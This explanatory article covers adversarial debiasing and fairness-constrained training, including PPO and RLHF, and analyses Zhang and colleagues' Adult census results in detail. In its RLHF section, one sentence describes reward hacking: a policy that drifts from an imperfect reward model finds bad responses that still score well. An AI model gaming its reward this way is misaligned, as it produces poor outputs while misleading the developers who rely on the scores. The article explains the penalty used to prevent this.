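# Adversarial Debiasing and Fairness-Aware PPO: Reducing Bias During Training

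## What it means to build fairness into training

In-training mitigation, also called in-processing, reduces bias in a machine-learning model by changing how the model learns. Training adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until a measure of error, the loss, is small or a measure of success, the reward, is large. An in-training method makes that measure include fairness between groups that differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race that should not be the basis for the model's decisions.

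Researchers build fairness into training in two main ways. In adversarial debiasing, they train the model against a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict the protected attribute from the model's output. The other way is to add a fairness term to the training objective. This works for ordinary classifiers and also in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. Most of the reinforcement-learning cases here use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that also played a large part in turning language models into chatbots.

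### Where the bias comes from, and why deleting a column does not remove it

Most of the bias comes from the data. One source is labels whose errors fall unevenly across groups. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a city that estimates crime rates from arrest records. People with no arrests may have committed crimes without being caught, and police catch more people where they patrol more, so a model trained on these records partly learns where police patrolled. Another source is a shortage of data. If a model has few examples from one group, it can be accurate for everyone else but little better than guessing for that group. Language models also learn stereotypes and derogatory language from their training data, which *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) describes as an enormous scale of uncurated internet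 data.

Deleting the protected attribute from the inputs fails to remove bias because other inputs carry the same information. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls these "redundant encodings", and the usual example is a postcode that correlates with race. COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants for their risk of reoffending, does not take race as an input. Yet *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that in Broward County, Florida, black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were more than twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labelled "risky".

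Deleting a protected attribute can even create unfairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer in a world where aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively. An insurer that prices on colour alone overcharges them. Adding race to a linear model corrects this, because the model can then subtract the part of the preference for red that race explains.

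Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) give a numerical example of this in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*. In their synthetic data, the group $r$ is 0 or 1, and the only other input, $u$, is a noisy measurement that averages about one point higher in group 1. An ordinary logistic regression learned roughly $\sigma(0.7u + 0.7r)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Dropping $r$ would still leave $u$, which correlates with the group. Adversarial training produced roughly $\sigma(0.6u - 0.6r + 0.6)$. The negative weight on $r$ cancels the group difference in $u$, a correction the model could make only because it had the protected attribute as an input.

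### Before, during or after training

Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by relabelling or reweighting examples. In-processing changes how the model is trained. Post-processing alters the finished model's outputs without changing the model; Hardt and colleagues, for example, set different decision thresholds for different groups. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) lists a newer fourth type, intra-processing, which changes how a trained language model behaves when it is used, without further training.

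In-processing has attracted the most work, at least for classifiers on tabular data. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) found 341 publications on bias mitigation. Of these, 212 used in-processing, 123 used pre-processing and 56 used post-processing, with some using more than one.

In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) argue for reducing bias during training by criticising the alternatives. Pre-processing methods typically look for one cleaned dataset to suit every learning algorithm, and in practice the resulting classifiers remain substantially unfair. Post-processing can come with proofs of fairness, but it is not guaranteed to find the most accurate fair classifier, and it requires the protected attribute at decision time, when the decision-maker may not have it. Agarwal and colleagues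 were proposing a rival method, so they had an interest in making these criticisms, though the one about access to the attribute seems hard to dispute. In-training mitigation has its own access problem, because an organisation that buys a finished model usually cannot retrain it.

### Five criteria at one loan desk

Suppose ten blue and ten green applicants ask a lender for a loan. Eight of the blue applicants and four of the green would repay. Here $Y=1$ means an applicant would repay, $\hat Y=1$ means the lender approves the loan, and $Z$ is the protected attribute, colour.

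**Demographic parity** requires equal approval rates:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Z=\text{blue}) = P(\hat Y=1\mid Z=\text{green}).$$

Approving six applicants of each colour satisfies demographic parity. American employment guidelines include a looser standard, the four-fifths rule, which requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. Approving eight blue and four green applicants would fail, because the green rate is only 50% of the blue rate. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity doesn't restrict which members of each group are approved, so the lender could choose the six best blue applicants and draw six green ones by lot.

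**Equalised odds** compares only people with the same true label:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Z=\text{blue},Y=y) = P(\hat Y=1\mid Z=\text{green},Y=y),\quad y\in\{0,1\}.$$

A lender that makes mistakes can meet equalized odds by approving the same share of repayers, and the same share of defaulters, in both groups. For example, it could approve six of the eight blue repayers and three of the four green ones (75% each), along with one of the two blue defaulters and three of the six green ones (50% each).

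**Equality of opportunity** keeps only the half of that condition that concerns repayers:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Z=\text{blue},Y=1) = P(\hat Y=1\mid Z=\text{green},Y=1).$$

The same lender would still satisfy it after turning away every green defaulter while continuing to approve one of the two blue ones.

**Conditional statistical parity** demands equal approval rates among people who match on some factor $L$ that the designer considers legitimate:

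$$P(\hat Y=1\mid L=\ell,Z=\text{blue}) = P(\hat Y=1\mid L=\ell,Z=\text{green}).$$

*Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) gives income as an example of a legitimate factor in loan decisions. Say six of ten blue applicants and two of ten green ones have high incomes, and the lender approves everyone with a high income and half of the rest. The lender then approves eight blue applicants and six green ones, and the criterion holds. Whether this is fair depends on whether income really is a legitimate factor. If past discrimination produced the income gap, the rule carries that gap into loan approvals.

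**Counterfactual fairness** concerns a single person. The decision should have the same probability in the actual world and in one where that person had belonged to the other group:

$$P(\hat Y_{Z\leftarrow z}(U)=y\mid X=x,Z=z) = P(\hat Y_{Z\leftarrow z'}(U)=y\mid X=x,Z=z).$$

Here $X$ stands for the person's other observed features, $U$ for background factors that nobody observes, and the arrow for setting the attribute to a value and letting the consequences follow. Suppose a well-qualified green applicant is unemployed because an employer was prejudiced. If the lender requires a job, she gets no loan. Had she been blue, she would have had the job and the loan, so the rule is unfair to her. Kusner and colleagues conclude from cases like this that even a perfect forecast of default fails the test when group membership affects who defaults. The test also requires a causal model of how the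 attribute affects everything else, and data alone are rarely enough to determine one. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a simpler variant that counts how many predictions change when the attribute changes and all other factors stay fixed. Any model that never receives the attribute passes this version automatically, even if it uses a proxy such as postcode.

The criteria can conflict, and the loan desk shows how.

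| Lender's rule | Approved (blue, green) | Repayers approved (blue, green) | Defaulters approved (blue, green) | Mistakes in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 8, 4 | 8 of 8, 4 of 4 | 0 of 2, 0 of 6 | 0 |
| Fallible, equal error rates | 7, 6 | 6 of 8, 3 of 4 | 1 of 2, 3 of 6 | 7 |
| Best six of each colour | 6, 6 | 6 of 8, 4 of 4 | 0 of 2, 2 of 6 | 4 |
| Best four of each colour | 4, 4 | 4 of 8, 4 of 4 | 0 of 2, 0 of 6 | 4 |

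The perfect forecast satisfies equalised odds but breaks demographic parity, while approving the best six of each colour satisfies demographic parity but breaks equalised odds. A rule can satisfy both only if it approves defaulters as readily as repayers, which makes it no better than a lottery at predicting repayment. To see why, suppose the lender approves a share $t$ of repayers and a share $f$ of defaulters, the same in both groups, as equalised odds requires. The blue approval rate is then $0.8t+0.2f$ and the green rate is $0.4t+0.6f$, and these are equal only if $t=f$. Whatever the training method, a designer who wants useful predictions has to choose between the two criteria whenever the groups repay at different rates.

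All of this requires a decision, and most of it also requires a true label. A chatbot's reply often has neither, so work on language models frequently uses a bias score instead, a measure of how stereotyped or hostile a single response is. A low average bias score does not show that the model treats groups equally.

### Two ways to write fairness into an objective

Adversarial debiasing is a minimax game. With $\theta$ for the main model's parameters and $\phi$ for the adversary's, the plain form is

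$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta)-\alpha\,L_{\text{adv}}(\theta,\phi).$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the model's error on its own job, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's error in predicting the protected attribute, and $\alpha$ sets how much the second matters. Training the adversary lowers $L_{\text{adv}}$, while training the model lowers the task error and pushes $L_{\text{adv}}$ back up. (Zhang and colleagues' own update rule adds a correction to this.)

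The adversary's input determines the fairness criterion. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the model's output. In the loan example, under a perfect forecast, an adversary that predicts "blue" for every approval and "green" for every refusal is right 14 times in 20. When the lender approves six of each colour, the same strategy is right 10 times in 20, no better than chance. For equalised odds, the adversary also receives the true label. It can then use the label to predict colour, because repayers are more often blue, but under a perfect forecast the decision adds no further information. Equality of opportunity only requires restricting the adversary's training set to people with $Y=1$.

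Zhang and colleagues prove that the fairness criterion holds if the adversary is as good as any predictor could be and the model's output still doesn't help it predict the protected attribute. A weak adversary's failure to predict the attribute is therefore little evidence that the criterion holds. They also acknowledge that their convergence argument relies on convexity assumptions that most neural networks don't satisfy, and that convergence is hard to guarantee in practice.

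The other general form needs no second network. Let $G(\theta)$ be the fairness gap, the measured difference between groups on the chosen criterion. The designer can minimise

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,G(\theta)$$

with a fixed weight $\lambda$. This is simple, but a given $\lambda$ has no meaning in itself: depending on the scale of the two terms, a weight of 1 may swamp the task or do nothing, and the designer finds out by training several models. The alternative is to state the largest tolerable gap, $c$, and let training find the weight:

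$$\min_\theta\max_{\lambda\ge0}\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\bigl(G(\theta)-c\bigr).$$

The weight $\lambda$ is now a Lagrange multiplier. After each model update, a typical algorithm multiplies $G-c$, the gap minus the tolerance, by a step size and adds the result to $\lambda$, never letting $\lambda$ fall below zero. With a gap of 0.40, as under the perfect forecast, and a tolerance of 0.05, a step size of 1 raises $\lambda$ by 0.35. The weight keeps growing until the gap is within tolerance, and then it falls.

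Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a game between one player who picks classifiers and another who picks multipliers, one for each constraint. In each round, the first player trains an ordinary classifier on examples whose error penalties depend on the multipliers, and the second raises the multipliers on violated constraints. The result is a randomised classifier, which draws one of the trained classifiers at random for each prediction. This randomisation ensures that the game has an equilibrium. A single neural network trained by gradient steps has no such guarantee, though many later methods use multipliers anyway. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) extends the same saddle-point problem to decisions with more than two outcomes.

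Defrance and colleagues distinguish methods with a tunable fairness strength from methods that guarantee a constraint is met, and note that the second kind fails outright if the constraint is unattainable. Some practitioners prefer improvement without a guarantee, since a guarantee tends to make something else worse.

### PPO, step by step

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards instead of a list of correct answers. Suppose the lender is now a software agent that handles applicants one at a time. At step $t$ it is in a state $s_t$ (the applicant's file and the bank's remaining funds), takes an action $a_t$ (approve or refuse) and receives a reward $r_t$ (profit or loss). Its policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is a network that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return from step $t$ is the discounted sum of rewards $r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$.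 The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less.

A loan approved in March may default in November, after hundreds of other decisions, so the raw return is a noisy verdict on any one of them. PPO therefore trains a second network, the critic or value function $V(s)$, to estimate the return to expect from a state. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the expected return from the state in general. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give the intuition: each update should make better-than-average actions more probable and worse-than-average ones less so. The simplest estimate of the advantage is

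$$\hat A_t = r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

If the critic's estimate for the current state is 10, the approval earned 1, the next state is worth 12 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the advantage is $1+10.8-10=1.8$. This one-step calculation relies heavily on the critic and inherits its errors. Looking many steps ahead reduces that reliance but adds more random variation. Generalised advantage estimation, the usual choice, takes a weighted average of estimates that look different numbers of steps ahead.

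PPO's own contribution is a limit on how far the policy moves. Data from an agent's interactions are expensive, so one would like to use each batch for several updates, but doing that naively often wrecks the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, track the probability ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

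where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the batch, and they maximise the average of

$$L^{\text{clip}}_t=\min\bigl(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\bigr).$$

The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. Suppose the old policy approved our applicant with probability 0.5 and the advantage was 1.8. Raising the probability to 0.6 makes the ratio 1.2 and the term 2.16. Raising it to 0.7 makes the ratio 1.4, but the term stays at 2.16, so going above 0.6 gains nothing on this batch. If the advantage were $-1.8$ and the probability rose to 0.7 by mistake, the minimum would pick the unclipped value, $-2.52$, and the penalty for moving in the wrong direction would apply in full.

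Two more terms complete the standard objective:

$$L_t=L^{\text{clip}}_t-c_1\bigl(V(s_t)-V^{\text{target}}_t\bigr)^2+c_2\,S[\pi_\theta](s_t).$$

The squared term is the value loss, which trains the critic to predict the returns the agent got. $S$ is the entropy of the policy, which measures how spread out its action probabilities are. Rewarding entropy keeps the agent from settling on one action too early. The algorithm runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps, computes advantages, takes several passes of gradient updates over the batch, and repeats with the new policy.

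Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. Clipping with $\epsilon=0.2$ averaged 0.82, while using no clipping or penalty averaged $-0.39$, worse than acting at random. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the clipped objective as the standard form. A designer who wants a fairer agent can change the reward, the advantage or this loss. Changing the reward also changes what the critic learns to predict, while adding a penalty to the loss acts on the policy directly.

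### From agents to language models

To train a language model this way, developers treat the prompt $x$ as the state and the response $y$ as the action, and derive the reward from human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the method. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give each response a score $R(x,y)$ such that the probability of someone preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma\bigl(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)\bigr)$. A response that scores one point higher is thus preferred about 73% of the time. PPO then trains the policy $\pi$ to maximise the average of $R(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over its own responses. The second term is a KL penalty, with strength $\beta$, that keeps $\pi$ near the model it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty is needed because the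 reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy that drifts far enough will find bad responses that score well, a failure known as reward hacking. Most early systems used PPO; later alternatives include direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model, and group relative policy optimisation, which drops the critic.

That objective does not refer to groups of people, and general preference training does not reliably make up for this omission. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this recipe to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. When told to be respectful, the InstructGPT models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. They showed no significant improvement over GPT-3 on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two tests of social stereotypes.

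### What counts as a capability cost

The drop in capability is how much worse the model does its main job than the same model trained without the fairness term. For a classifier, it is a drop in accuracy. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show why some loss is normal. Without constraints, the best rule applies one risk threshold to everyone, while demographic parity generally requires a different threshold for each group. Their proof assumes the labels are correct. When the labels are biased, as arrest records are, some of the lost accuracy is accuracy at reproducing the bias, and it is not clear that this part is worth recovering.

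Accuracy also doesn't show which group the mistakes harm. In the loan example, approving the best six applicants of each colour and approving the best four both produce four mistakes in 20 and no gap in approval rates. With six approvals each, two more green applicants get loans than under the perfect forecast. With four each, four creditworthy blue applicants lose their loans and no green applicant gains anything. This second outcome is called levelling down, and it is visible only in the separate figures for each group.

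For a text encoder, a network that turns text into a list of numbers for other models to use, the tradeoff for fairness is lower accuracy on the tasks that depend on those numbers. For a reinforcement-learning agent, it is a lower return on the original reward, which might measure profit or infections prevented. For a reward model, it is less frequent agreement with human preferences on pairs outside its training data.

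Training a language model for fairness may lower its performance on unrelated tasks, so researchers also test its general knowledge, reading and reasoning. InstructGPT's preference training lowered scores on reading-comprehension questions and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and recovered most of the lost performance by mixing some of the original text-prediction training back into the PPO updates.

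## A census income classifier trained against an adversary

The best-known demonstration of adversarial debiasing uses the Adult dataset, census records of about 45,000 people in the United States. The task is to use facts such as age, education, occupation and working hours to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Sex is the protected attribute. In 2018 Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier that made mistakes at nearly the same rates for women and men, and it lost only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. Most of the extra mistakes were in predictions about women, as can be calculated from the published counts of right and wrong predictions for each sex.

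### Gradient reversal and other forerunners

The technique came to fairness from domain adaptation, the problem of making a model trained on one kind of data work on another. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, considered cases such as having labels for synthetic images but not for real ones. They split a network into a feature extractor and a label predictor, then added a domain classifier trained to predict from the features whether an image is synthetic or real. If the classifier fails, the features are similar for both kinds of image, so a label predictor trained on one should work on the other.

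To make it fail, Ganin and Lempitsky put a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier. A gradient lists how steeply a loss rises with each of a model's parameters, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. When features pass forward through the layer, it leaves them unchanged. When gradients pass back through it, it multiplies them by $-\lambda$. The domain classifier therefore learns to separate the domains while the extractor, which gets the same signal with the sign flipped, learns to make them inseparable. With $L_y$ for the label loss, $L_d$ for the domain classifier's loss and $\mu$ for the step size, the extractor's parameters $\theta_f$ change by

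$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_f}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_f}\right).$$

Adversarial domain adaptation becomes a fairness method when the adversary predicts a person's sex instead of the domain. Edwards and Storkey (2015) credit domain adaptation as the inspiration for *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, which already used the Adult data. Their adversary took an internal representation of each record as input. They found it hard to keep the adversary and the main network balanced, because an adversary that is too good gives the main network only weak gradients, while one that is too poor gives it uninformative ones. It sometimes helped to pause the adversary's training when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and to pause the main network's training when the adversary's accuracy fell below one such as 60%.

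*Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017) also used the reversed gradient, and tested how the choice of records used to train the adversary affects the results. Training the adversary only on high earners did most to narrow the gap between high-earning women and men, and training it only on low earners did most to narrow the gap among low earners. Balancing the adversary's examples between the sexes made its effect much stronger and the results steadier across ten runs, though accuracy fell further. In most cases 500 examples, 1.5% of the training data, were enough to make a clear difference, which is useful to an organisation that knows the protected attribute for only a few of its customers.

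Zhang and colleagues gave their adversary the model's output instead of a hidden layer. Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer had already done this in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (2016), where they wanted a particle physics classifier whose score did not depend on uncertain experimental conditions. Because the adversary receives only the output, training should make the prediction independent of sex, but the hidden layers may still contain plenty of information about it, which matters if someone else reuses them.

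### The predictor's update

What Zhang and colleagues added to plain gradient reversal is a projection term. Let $g$ be the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the predictor's weights, and $h$ the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the same weights. At each step the predictor moves its weights against

$$g-\operatorname{proj}_h g-\alpha h,\qquad \operatorname{proj}_h g=\frac{g\cdot h}{h\cdot h}\,h.$$

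Updating with $g$ alone would be ordinary training. Subtracting the projection removes the part of $g$ that lies along $h$, so learning the task doesn't change the adversary's loss. Subtracting $\alpha h$ then raises that loss.

Suppose the predictor has two weights, with $g=(3,1)$ and $h=(1,0)$. A small step of size $\eta$ changes each loss by roughly $-\eta$ times the dot product of the update with that loss's gradient.

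| Rule | Update | Change in prediction loss | Change in adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | $(3,1)$ | $-10\eta$ | $-3\eta$ |
| Plain subtraction, $\alpha=1$ | $(2,1)$ | $-7\eta$ | $-2\eta$ |
| Full rule, $\alpha=0$ | $(0,1)$ | $-\eta$ | $0$ |
| Full rule, $\alpha=1$ | $(-1,1)$ | $+2\eta$ | $+\eta$ |

Plain subtraction, the method used in gradient reversal, still helps the adversary here. It slows the leak of information about sex, but would need an $\alpha$ above 3 to reverse it. The full rule with $\alpha=0$ leaves the adversary's loss unchanged. That is not enough in practice, because each gradient comes from a random batch of data, and Zhang and colleagues expect the noise to help the adversary eventually. With $\alpha=1$, the adversary's loss and the prediction loss both rise, as they do for these two gradients at any $\alpha$ above one third. A rising prediction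 loss doesn't by itself mean that training has gone wrong, because a model that has been relying on sex has to unlearn something.

Collecting the terms in $h$ turns the full rule into $g-(\alpha+\frac{g\cdot h}{h\cdot h})h$, which is plain subtraction with a weight that grows as the two gradients agree more. In the example, the effective weight is $1+3=4$.

The projection has a drawback when $g\cdot h$ is negative. If $g$ is changed to $(-3,1)$, learning the task already makes sex harder to predict. Plain subtraction with $\alpha=1$ now cuts the prediction loss by $13\eta$ and raises the adversary's by $4\eta$. The full rule removes the helpful component of $g$ along $h$, so it cuts the prediction loss by only $4\eta$ and raises the adversary's by only $\eta$. Applying the projection only when $g\cdot h$ is positive would avoid this.

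Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification*, compared updates with and without the projection on Adult and on copies of it in which they changed the income labels to correlate more strongly with sex. The projected update always brought the two sexes' rates of positive predictions closer together. Plain subtraction can make the model less fair at every step if nearly everyone in one group has a low income, because accuracy and parity then conflict too strongly. In their runs $\alpha$ shrank over time, and how fast it shrank made little difference, which suggests that the projection accounted for most of the improvement. However, they were testing their own variant, whose adversary includes a direct penalty on the difference in average scores. When they ran an existing implementation of Zhang and colleagues' method on the three datasets with the strongest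 correlations, it returned the same prediction for everybody, which satisfies demographic parity but is useless for classification.

### Why defeating the best adversary implies parity

The argument for the method uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about a person's group when nothing else is known about them, and it equals one bit when there are two groups of equal size. $H(Z\mid\hat Y)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the model's prediction. The best possible adversary outputs the correct probability of each group given the prediction, and its average loss is $H(Z\mid\hat Y)$. This loss is never greater than $H(Z)$, and it equals $H(Z)$ only if the prediction and the group are independent. So if the best possible adversary still has a loss of $H(Z)$, demographic parity holds.

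At the loan desk with ten blue and ten green applicants, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. A lender with a perfect forecast approves eight blue applicants and four green ones. One third of the approved applicants are green, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about their colour. One quarter of the refused applicants are blue, which leaves 0.811 bits. The weighted average is 0.875 bits, which is below 1 bit, so an adversary can use the decisions to lower its loss. If the lender approves six applicants of each colour, the adversary's lowest possible loss goes back up to 1 bit.

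Changing the adversary's inputs or training examples changes the loss that it has to beat.

| Criterion | The adversary receives | It trains on | Its best loss if the criterion holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Prediction | Everyone | $H(Z)$ |
| Equalised odds | Prediction and true label | Everyone | $H(Z\mid Y)$ |
| Equality of opportunity | Prediction | People with $Y=1$ | $H(Z\mid Y=1)$ |

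In the loan example, $H(Z\mid Y)$ is 0.875 bits. A perfect forecast leaves the adversary's loss at that value, so it passes the test for equalised odds. In all three rows, "prediction" means the model's probability rather than its yes-or-no decision, because gradients cannot pass back through a hard cut-off.

Zhang and colleagues argue that if both networks converge, the adversary gains nothing from the prediction. At that point, neither network could do better by changing its strategy. The adversary could ignore the prediction, so its final loss cannot be higher than the loss from doing that. The predictor could give everyone the same output, so the adversary's final loss cannot be lower than its loss against a constant output. These two limits are equal, so the adversary's final loss is the same as if it had ignored the prediction.

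This argument does not cover most neural networks, because it requires the adversary's loss to be convex (bowl-shaped) in the adversary's weights and concave (dome-shaped) in the predictor's, so that the best option nearby is also the best option anywhere. It also assumes that training converges, but two networks that keep adjusting to each other may not settle. Louppe and colleagues, who had used the same entropy argument, did not prove convergence for an adversary that takes a limited number of steps between the predictor's updates. Celis and Keswani prove a convergence result for their variant, but they also assume concavity.

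The entropy step also needs an optimal adversary, which Edwards and Storkey call unrealistic to expect. In practice, training alternates small updates to the model and the adversary. The adversary can also be too simple. Zhang and colleagues point out that a linear adversary can guarantee only that no linear relationship remains between the prediction and the protected attribute, so nonlinear ones may remain.

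Louppe and colleagues note that when the attribute affects where the best decision boundary lies, no model can be both optimal and independent of the attribute. Similarly, a difference in the groups' true rates sets a minimum error for any classifier that satisfies demographic parity, however it is trained.

### What the negative weight does

In Zhang and colleagues' synthetic example, each person has a hidden quantity $v$, which averages 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. The model's inputs are group membership $r$ and a measurement $u$, which is $v$ plus noise. The true label is 1 when a second noisy copy of $v$ is positive. Adversarial training changed the model from about $\sigma(0.7u+0.7r)$ to $\sigma(0.6u-0.6r+0.6)$, giving group membership a negative weight. Subtracting $r$ from $u$ removes the difference between the groups, so the new score has the same distribution in both.

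With a cut-off of one half, the ordinary model gives a positive prediction to 50% of group 0 and 92% of group 1. The true shares are 50% and 76%, so the cut-off turns a real difference of 26 points into a predicted one of 42. The debiased model gives a positive prediction to 76% of each group, but it does so by giving people with the same measurement different scores depending on their group. Someone with a measurement of 1 gets a score of 0.77 in group 0 and 0.65 in group 1. That may be a reasonable correction when the difference in $u$ comes from past discrimination, but in this example the difference in $u$ reflects a real difference in the outcome the model is predicting.

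Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Here the protected attribute was a continuous measure of how gendered a word is. They trained a small model to complete analogies. For "he is to she as doctor is to", the ordinary model's top suggestions were "nurse", "nanny" and "fiancée". After debiasing, they were "nurse", "obstetrician" and "pediatrician". "Nurse" stayed first because it was the nearest neighbour of "doctor" in these embeddings regardless of gender. The evidence is mostly examples like this one, and it is much more limited than the evidence on income.

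### The result on the Adult data

For the income task, Zhang and colleagues aimed for equalised odds. The predictor was a logistic regression on nearly all the columns in the data, including sex and a relationship column with values such as "wife" and "husband". Whoever used the model would therefore need to know each person's sex at decision time, so this version lacks a supposed advantage of in-training methods over post-processing.

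The adversary first sharpens the prediction $\hat y$ into a number $s$, and then combines it with the true label $y$ to guess sex:

$$s=\sigma\bigl((1+|c|)\,\sigma^{-1}(\hat y)\bigr),\qquad \hat z=w\cdot[s,\;sy,\;s(1-y)]+b.$$

Here $w$, $b$ and $c$ are learned. When $c$ is large, $s$ is close to 1 for predictions above one half and close to 0 for the rest, so the adversary relies mainly on the decision rather than the exact probability. The formula multiplies all three inputs by $s$, so when $s$ is near 0, the adversary's output is almost the same whether true income is low or high. About four-fifths of the people in the test set received a low-income prediction, and for them the adversary makes little use of the label. It therefore falls short of the optimal adversary in the entropy proof, although Zhang and colleagues consider it powerful enough to exploit any departure from equalised odds.

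They trained the model once with debiasing and once without, and tested both versions on 16,281 people. Debiasing lowered overall accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5%. In the table below, a positive prediction means a predicted income above $50,000. The first two rows are the published error rates, and the others are calculated from the published counts.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
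|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners wrongly predicted high (false positive rate) | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| High earners wrongly predicted low (false negative rate) | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% |
| Share with a positive prediction | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |
| Share of positive predictions that are correct | 73.0% | 51.1% | 74.7% | 77.5% |

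The gap in false positive rates shrank from 6.7 points to 0.5, and the gap in false negative rates from 8.2 points to 1.1. This is a large improvement by the criterion Zhang and colleagues chose. They report that neither remaining gap is statistically significant, but the test set has only 590 high-earning women, so the significance test could easily miss a true gap of about four points in false negative rates. It also doesn't measure how much the result would vary if they trained the model again.

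The classifier still gives positive predictions to a much larger share of men than of women. The gap narrowed from 17.2 points to 10.0, but women's rate is only 54% of men's, well short of the 80% required by the four-fifths rule. Most of the remaining gap follows from the fairness criterion. In the test set, 10.9% of women and 30.0% of men have high incomes, so any classifier with roughly these error rates for both sexes would leave a gap of about 9.4 points.

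Debiasing lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, which looks small partly because predicting a low income for everybody would already be right 76.4% of the time. The ordinary classifier improves on that baseline by 9.6 points, and debiasing loses about a sixth of that improvement.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that they equalised the error rates better than Beutel and colleagues had, but this comparison is hard to rely on. Their table gives Beutel and colleagues' classifier, before debiasing, gaps of about 7 points in false positives and 12 in false negatives, whereas Beutel and colleagues themselves report about 11 and 6. The two figures may have been swapped, although even then they don't match exactly.

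### Who bore the cost

Debiasing added 249 mistakes, and 191 of them were about women, who make up a third of the test set. The debiased classifier was 89.4% accurate for women, barely above the 89.1% it would have reached by predicting a low income for every woman. Accuracy for men hardly changed, though the classifier made a different kind of mistake about them.

The gap in false negatives closed almost entirely because the debiased classifier missed more high-earning men. The ordinary classifier correctly identified 2,062 of the 3,256 high-earning men, and the debiased one identified 1,840. Among the 590 high-earning women, the number rose from 325 to 327.

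Debiasing also made predictions worse for low-earning women. The classifier wrongly predicted a high income for 120 of them before debiasing and 313 afterwards, while the same mistake fell from 697 to 533 among men. The extra positive predictions did not catch more high-earning women, as a lower cut-off for women would have done, because the classifier became worse at telling high-earning women from low-earning ones. Equalised odds encourages this because it requires the same false positive and false negative rates for both groups, and incomes were easier to predict for women than for men. Making predictions for men as good as those for women would require better data or a better model, so it is easier to equalise the rates by making predictions for women worse.

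Whether a false positive harms anyone depends on how the prediction is used. If a positive prediction leads to a loan offer, some low-earning women gain access to credit, though some of them perhaps take on debts they cannot repay, and some high-earning men lose out. If it triggers a tax inspection, the extra false positives are a burden on women. Positive predictions are also now right only about half the time for women, compared with more than three-quarters of the time for men, and a lender who noticed this might start to give less weight to women's approvals. Adult is a benchmark that isn't tied to a real decision, so we cannot tell from the data which of these effects matters most.

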